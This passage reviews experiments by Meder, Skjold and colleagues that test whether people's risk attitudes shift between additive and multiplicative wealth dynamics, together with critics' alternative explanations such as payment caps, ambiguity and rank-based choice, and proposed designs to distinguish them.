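The researchers aimed for 20 participants, but one fell asleep and another failed to learn the task, leaving 18. Each participant came on two days, one additive and one multiplicative, in random order, and made their choices inside a brain scanner. They started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They then saw nine abstract images, 37 times each, and watched how each one changed their wealth. On the additive day, the images changed wealth by −428 to +428 kroner, in equal steps. On the multiplicative day, the images multiplied wealth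 by factors from 0.447 to 2.239, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale.

Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles. Each gamble was a pair of images, with a 50% chance of getting either one. Participants didn't see the outcomes. At the end of each day, the computer drew ten of the gambles they had chosen and applied them to their wealth. Participants kept the result, limited to between 0 and 2,000 kroner a day, plus 1,020 kroner for their time.

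The most likely value of A was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and A rose for every participant.

Meder and colleagues also compared three models of the choices. The first was a version of prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge gains and losses separately and give losses more weight. The second gave each person a single A for both days. The third was the growth model, with average values of A fixed at 0 and 1. The probability that the growth model described more participants than either of the others was 0.976. Because only the growth model let a person's attitude to risk change between days, this result is good evidence that the attitude changed but much weaker evidence that growth was the reason.

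The raw choices support the growth model less clearly than the estimates do. Linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those, participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as the growth model predicts. They also chose it 49% of the time on the additive day, when a growth maximiser would nearly always have chosen the one favoured by linear utility. Many of the other choices could not show participants' attitudes to risk. Apart from 24 attention checks, the choices came from 144 pairings of gambles, and in half of these one gamble had both the larger gain and the smaller loss.

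### A larger follow-up

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with more people and a cleaner design, and registered their analysis in advance. They recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, excluding two who didn't meet the entry criteria and eight who couldn't reliably pick the better of two images. Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the first experiment, are co-authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

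Participants played both games on one day, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. In each game they started with 1,000 points, watched 135 image presentations and made 160 choices, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. This time their wealth stayed on the screen, and a coin toss settled each gamble immediately. Skjold and colleagues also dropped every pairing in which one gamble was plainly better. Each of the remaining 126 pairings set the best and worst of four images against the middle two.

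| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per game | 312 | 160 |
| Outcomes | Hidden; ten applied at the end | Shown and applied after every choice |
| A, additive game | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A, multiplicative game | 1.15 | 1.06 |

In the follow-up, the 95% intervals for the group estimates were −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive game and 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative game. Differences between the games in luck, final wealth or the variance of wealth didn't account for the higher estimates in the multiplicative game.

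All 58 participants had a higher A in the multiplicative game, but this unanimity partly reflects the method. Skjold and colleagues estimated each person's A partly from the rest of the group's choices in the same game. This makes the estimates less noisy, but it also pulls them towards the group's average for that game, so individuals look more alike than they are. In this experiment, the game affected behaviour more than personality did, but people who were more cautious in one game still tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

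### Quick and slow choices

Time pressure may be part of the explanation. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) ran several stated-choice experiments, asking people which option they would take, with and without a time limit. According to Skjold and colleagues, respondents were more cautious under multiplicative than additive dynamics only when they had to hurry. In *The Brussels experiment*, Vanhoyweghen interprets this as a sign that intuition favours long-run growth, while expected values can mislead people who have time to think.

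Both Copenhagen experiments also limited the time for each choice. If the effect depends on people choosing quickly, it may have little bearing on how they choose a pension or a mortgage.

Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people choose how much to stake over many rounds of a favourable compounding bet. Skjold and colleagues report that players staked about 15% of their money on average, compared with the growth-optimal 20%, and that stakes varied widely between players. The study had no additive game for comparison, so it can't show whether people choose differently when rewards add instead of compounding.

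### Looking ahead to the final payment

The dispute over these results is about what else differed between the two games. Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the first experiment, object that it tested expected utility one choice at a time, as if participants were paid after each gamble. Participants received only the final sum, so they argue that expected utility should apply to that sum. On this view, a participant with a fixed utility function would look for the sequence of choices that leads to the best distribution of final payments.

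Adam Goldstein argued in 2020 that such a calculation predicts the shift that the experiment found. For example, suppose a person with logarithmic utility has $1,000 and will also play ten rounds that each add $100 or cost $50. They expect to end up richer, so a small extra gamble worries them less, and they treat it as if A were 0.87. If the ten rounds multiplied wealth instead, A would stay at 1, because changes in log wealth add up round by round.

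Meder and colleagues replied that participants couldn't have planned this way because they didn't know how many gambles they would face, which ones would count or how much money they had. By Goldstein's own calculation, looking two rounds ahead lowers A only from 1 to 0.98, and looking further ahead quickly becomes too complicated for anyone. The experiment's gambles also had large swings, which work against the mechanism. The person with 1,000 kroner who must play one more round that adds 321 or costs 214 treats a small extra gamble as if A were 1.08, so the prospect of later rounds makes them more cautious.

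The limit on payments is a more serious problem. Suppose a participant wants only the highest expected payment, has 1,000 kroner and picks the same kind of gamble from the first table every time. After ten draws, with the payment limited to between 0 and 2,000 kroner, the expected payments are:

| | Always wide | Always narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Additive game | 1,297 kroner | 1,000 kroner |
| Multiplicative game | 1,046 kroner | 1,672 kroner |

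This person switches from the wide gamble to the narrow one just as a growth maximiser does, although their utility is linear in both games. In the multiplicative game, the wide gamble's expected value comes from rare, huge gains that the limit removes. Meder and colleagues' printed instructions don't mention the limit, so participants may not have known about it. The follow-up paid up to 5,000 kroner and found almost the same values of A, so the limit is unlikely to be the main cause.

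Collins points out that the follow-up's payment rule was also flawed. It paid people according to their share of the points within a rolling group of ten, which caps winnings and makes each further gain worth less. If x is a participant's points and Y the points of the other nine, the payment is proportional to x/(x + Y). A person who cares only about expected payment then has an A of twice their share of the points, which is 0.2 for an average participant and 1 for someone with half the points. The rule therefore encourages some caution, mostly in people who are far ahead, and fortunes spread out more in the multiplicative game. Despite his objections, Collins calls the result strong.

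### Money in the game and money in the bank

Both experiments measured A using only the money in the game. A growth maximiser with 100,000 kroner in savings would value a prize of a few hundred kroner almost linearly, whichever game it came from. An A close to 1 in the multiplicative game therefore fits growth maximisation only if participants treated the game's money as if it were all they had.

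Collins makes a similar point and says that explaining this narrow focus requires some psychology, which ergodicity economics was supposed to make unnecessary. The same difficulty affects expected utility theory if utility depends on total wealth. Meder and colleagues limit their claim to wealth within the game and make no claims about decisions outside the laboratory.

The additive game also differs slightly from the one in the theory. Linear utility is growth-optimal if debts don't matter, but real people can go broke. In Collins's simulation of the fixed-stake coin game, 5,433 of 10,000 players fell to zero or below at some point in 100 rounds. Someone used to that risk might stay a little cautious even in a game without it. Skjold and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why A was slightly above zero in both additive games.

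### Ambiguity and ranking

Doctor and colleagues' other main objection is that the multiplicative game is harder to assess. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and many dislike gambles whose probabilities they don't know. If the multiplicative game seemed less clear to participants, that alone could have made them more cautious in it. Collins adds that the images created ambiguity, because participants had to remember what each one did.

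Doctor and colleagues also criticise the version of prospect theory that Meder and colleagues tested for leaving out probability weighting, the tendency to treat a 50% chance as if it were larger or smaller. For example, a person with linear utility who gives the better outcome a weight of 0.45 values an even chance of 90 or 10 at 46, and an even chance of 60 or 40 at 49, so they look risk-averse. Such weighting could raise A in both games, but since it is the same in each, it doesn't obviously explain a gap of about 1 between them.

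Skjold and colleagues reply that participants identified the better of two images equally well in both games, and that the gap was the same in the first and second halves of the choices. But people can pick the better image if they know only how the images rank, so this test can't show that they had learned the sizes of the changes equally well.

A participant who knows only the order of the images can also choose like a growth maximiser. Suppose the participant scores the images from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and picks the gamble with the higher total. In the first experiment, the images were evenly spaced in kroner on the additive day and in logarithms on the multiplicative day, so adding ranks gives the same choices as adding those amounts. The participant's A would come out at 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, even with no interest in growth.

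The follow-up spaced the images less evenly, but not enough to rule this out. The two gambles have different rank totals in 92 of its 126 pairings, and in all 92 the gamble with the higher total is growth-optimal in both games. Ranking would produce both values, whereas ambiguity alone would produce more caution in the multiplicative game but not a value close to 1.

### Telling the explanations apart

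The simplest way to distinguish ranking from growth maximisation is to space the images so that the two strategies lead to different choices. Suppose five images in an additive game change wealth by −100, −50, +20, +60 and +400, and are ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A gamble on −100 or +400 has a rank total of 6 and gains 150 on average, while a gamble on +20 or +60 has a rank total of 7 and gains 40. A growth maximiser picks the first, and someone who adds ranks picks the second. Printing the amounts or percentages on the screen would also remove most of the ambiguity, and would show whether the effect persists when people can calculate.

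Lawson says a fair comparison with multi-period expected utility would require participants to know how many choices they will make and to learn each outcome immediately. The follow-up met the second condition. Even with both conditions met, Lawson notes, no one could plan through a game as long as the original, and expected utility theory doesn't specify a person's utility function. A game of two or three rounds would make planning feasible, and researchers could measure each participant's utility function with one-off gambles, then use it to predict their choices in the multi-round game. Payment should be a fixed share of final wealth, without a cap or a comparison with other participants.

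Square-root dynamics, in which each round adds a random amount to the square root of wealth, would test the growth theory more severely. A growth maximiser would then have an A of 0.5. If people are instead cautious because the calculation is hard, A should be at least as high as in the multiplicative game, since changes in a square root are harder to work out than percentages.
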